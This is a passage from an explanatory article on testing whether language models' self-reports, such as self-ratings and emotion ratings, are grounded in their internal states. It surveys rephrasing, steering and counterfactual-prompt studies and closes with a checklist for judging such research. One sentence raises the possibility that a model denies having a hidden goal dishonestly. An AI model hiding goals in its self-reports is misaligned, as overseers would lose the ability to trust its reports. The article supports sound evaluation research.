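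- Check whether the model's confidence in its reports matches how often they are right.

Rephrasing is the easiest because it needs no access to activations. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), different framing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average self-rating by 1.48 points and GPT-5.1's by only 0.38. A control condition left Claude's rating unchanged. A report that changes this much with the wording is unreliable, but a consistent report may just be a sentence the model learned in training.

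Changing the state is a better test of grounding, though it can also mislead. *Don't Ask* (2026) examined models' numerical ratings of their emotional states. Shifting the activations along an emotion's direction changed the ratings as expected, but a rating was often more closely related to the probe for a different emotion than to the probe for the emotion being rated. A researcher who tested only whether the rating moved would have approved a measure that could not distinguish between emotions.

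*Counterfactual Self Reports Not Well Posed* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite test, keeping the intervention fixed and changing the examples in the prompt. When the examples came from a different intervention, the reports of three open models shifted towards the answers for that intervention. Telling the models which intervention the question was about reduced the shift. The invented test has no examples in its prompt, but many studies include them, and the models in those studies may be copying the pattern of the example answers.

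None of the four checks from Barez and colleagues compares the model with someone who has read the same text. That comparison decided the naming result in the invented test, and it is the main advantage of Ferrara's method. But Ferrara's method needs a known alteration, so it can't directly validate a report about a preference the model acquired in training. Atkinson and colleagues compare the parts used for choosing with those used for reporting, which is more promising for such reports, although their method can't yet judge a single model.

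Barez and colleagues also warn against relying on self-reports alone to show that something is absent. A model that accurately names planted concepts could still be wrong or dishonest when it denies having a hidden goal.

### A checklist for someone else's study

These questions apply to studies of people as well as models, except for the third.

1. Did chance choose the target, and could anyone who knew it have influenced the report or the score?
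2. How often did the same question get a yes when there was nothing to detect?
3. Did the meaningless changes disrupt the model as much as the real ones?
4. How well would someone do with only the ordinary evidence, such as the visible text, a remark in a transcript or a cough in the corridor?
5. How many different targets account for the successes, and does the chance figure allow for favourite answers?
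6. Did the researchers fix the questions, the scoring and the stopping point in advance, and did they account for every missing or unreadable answer?
7. If the result was negative, had the same test succeeded with someone or something known to have the information?
8. Did the report change when the researchers changed only the target?
9. Which parts of the report did anyone actually check, and does the conclusion rely on the rest?
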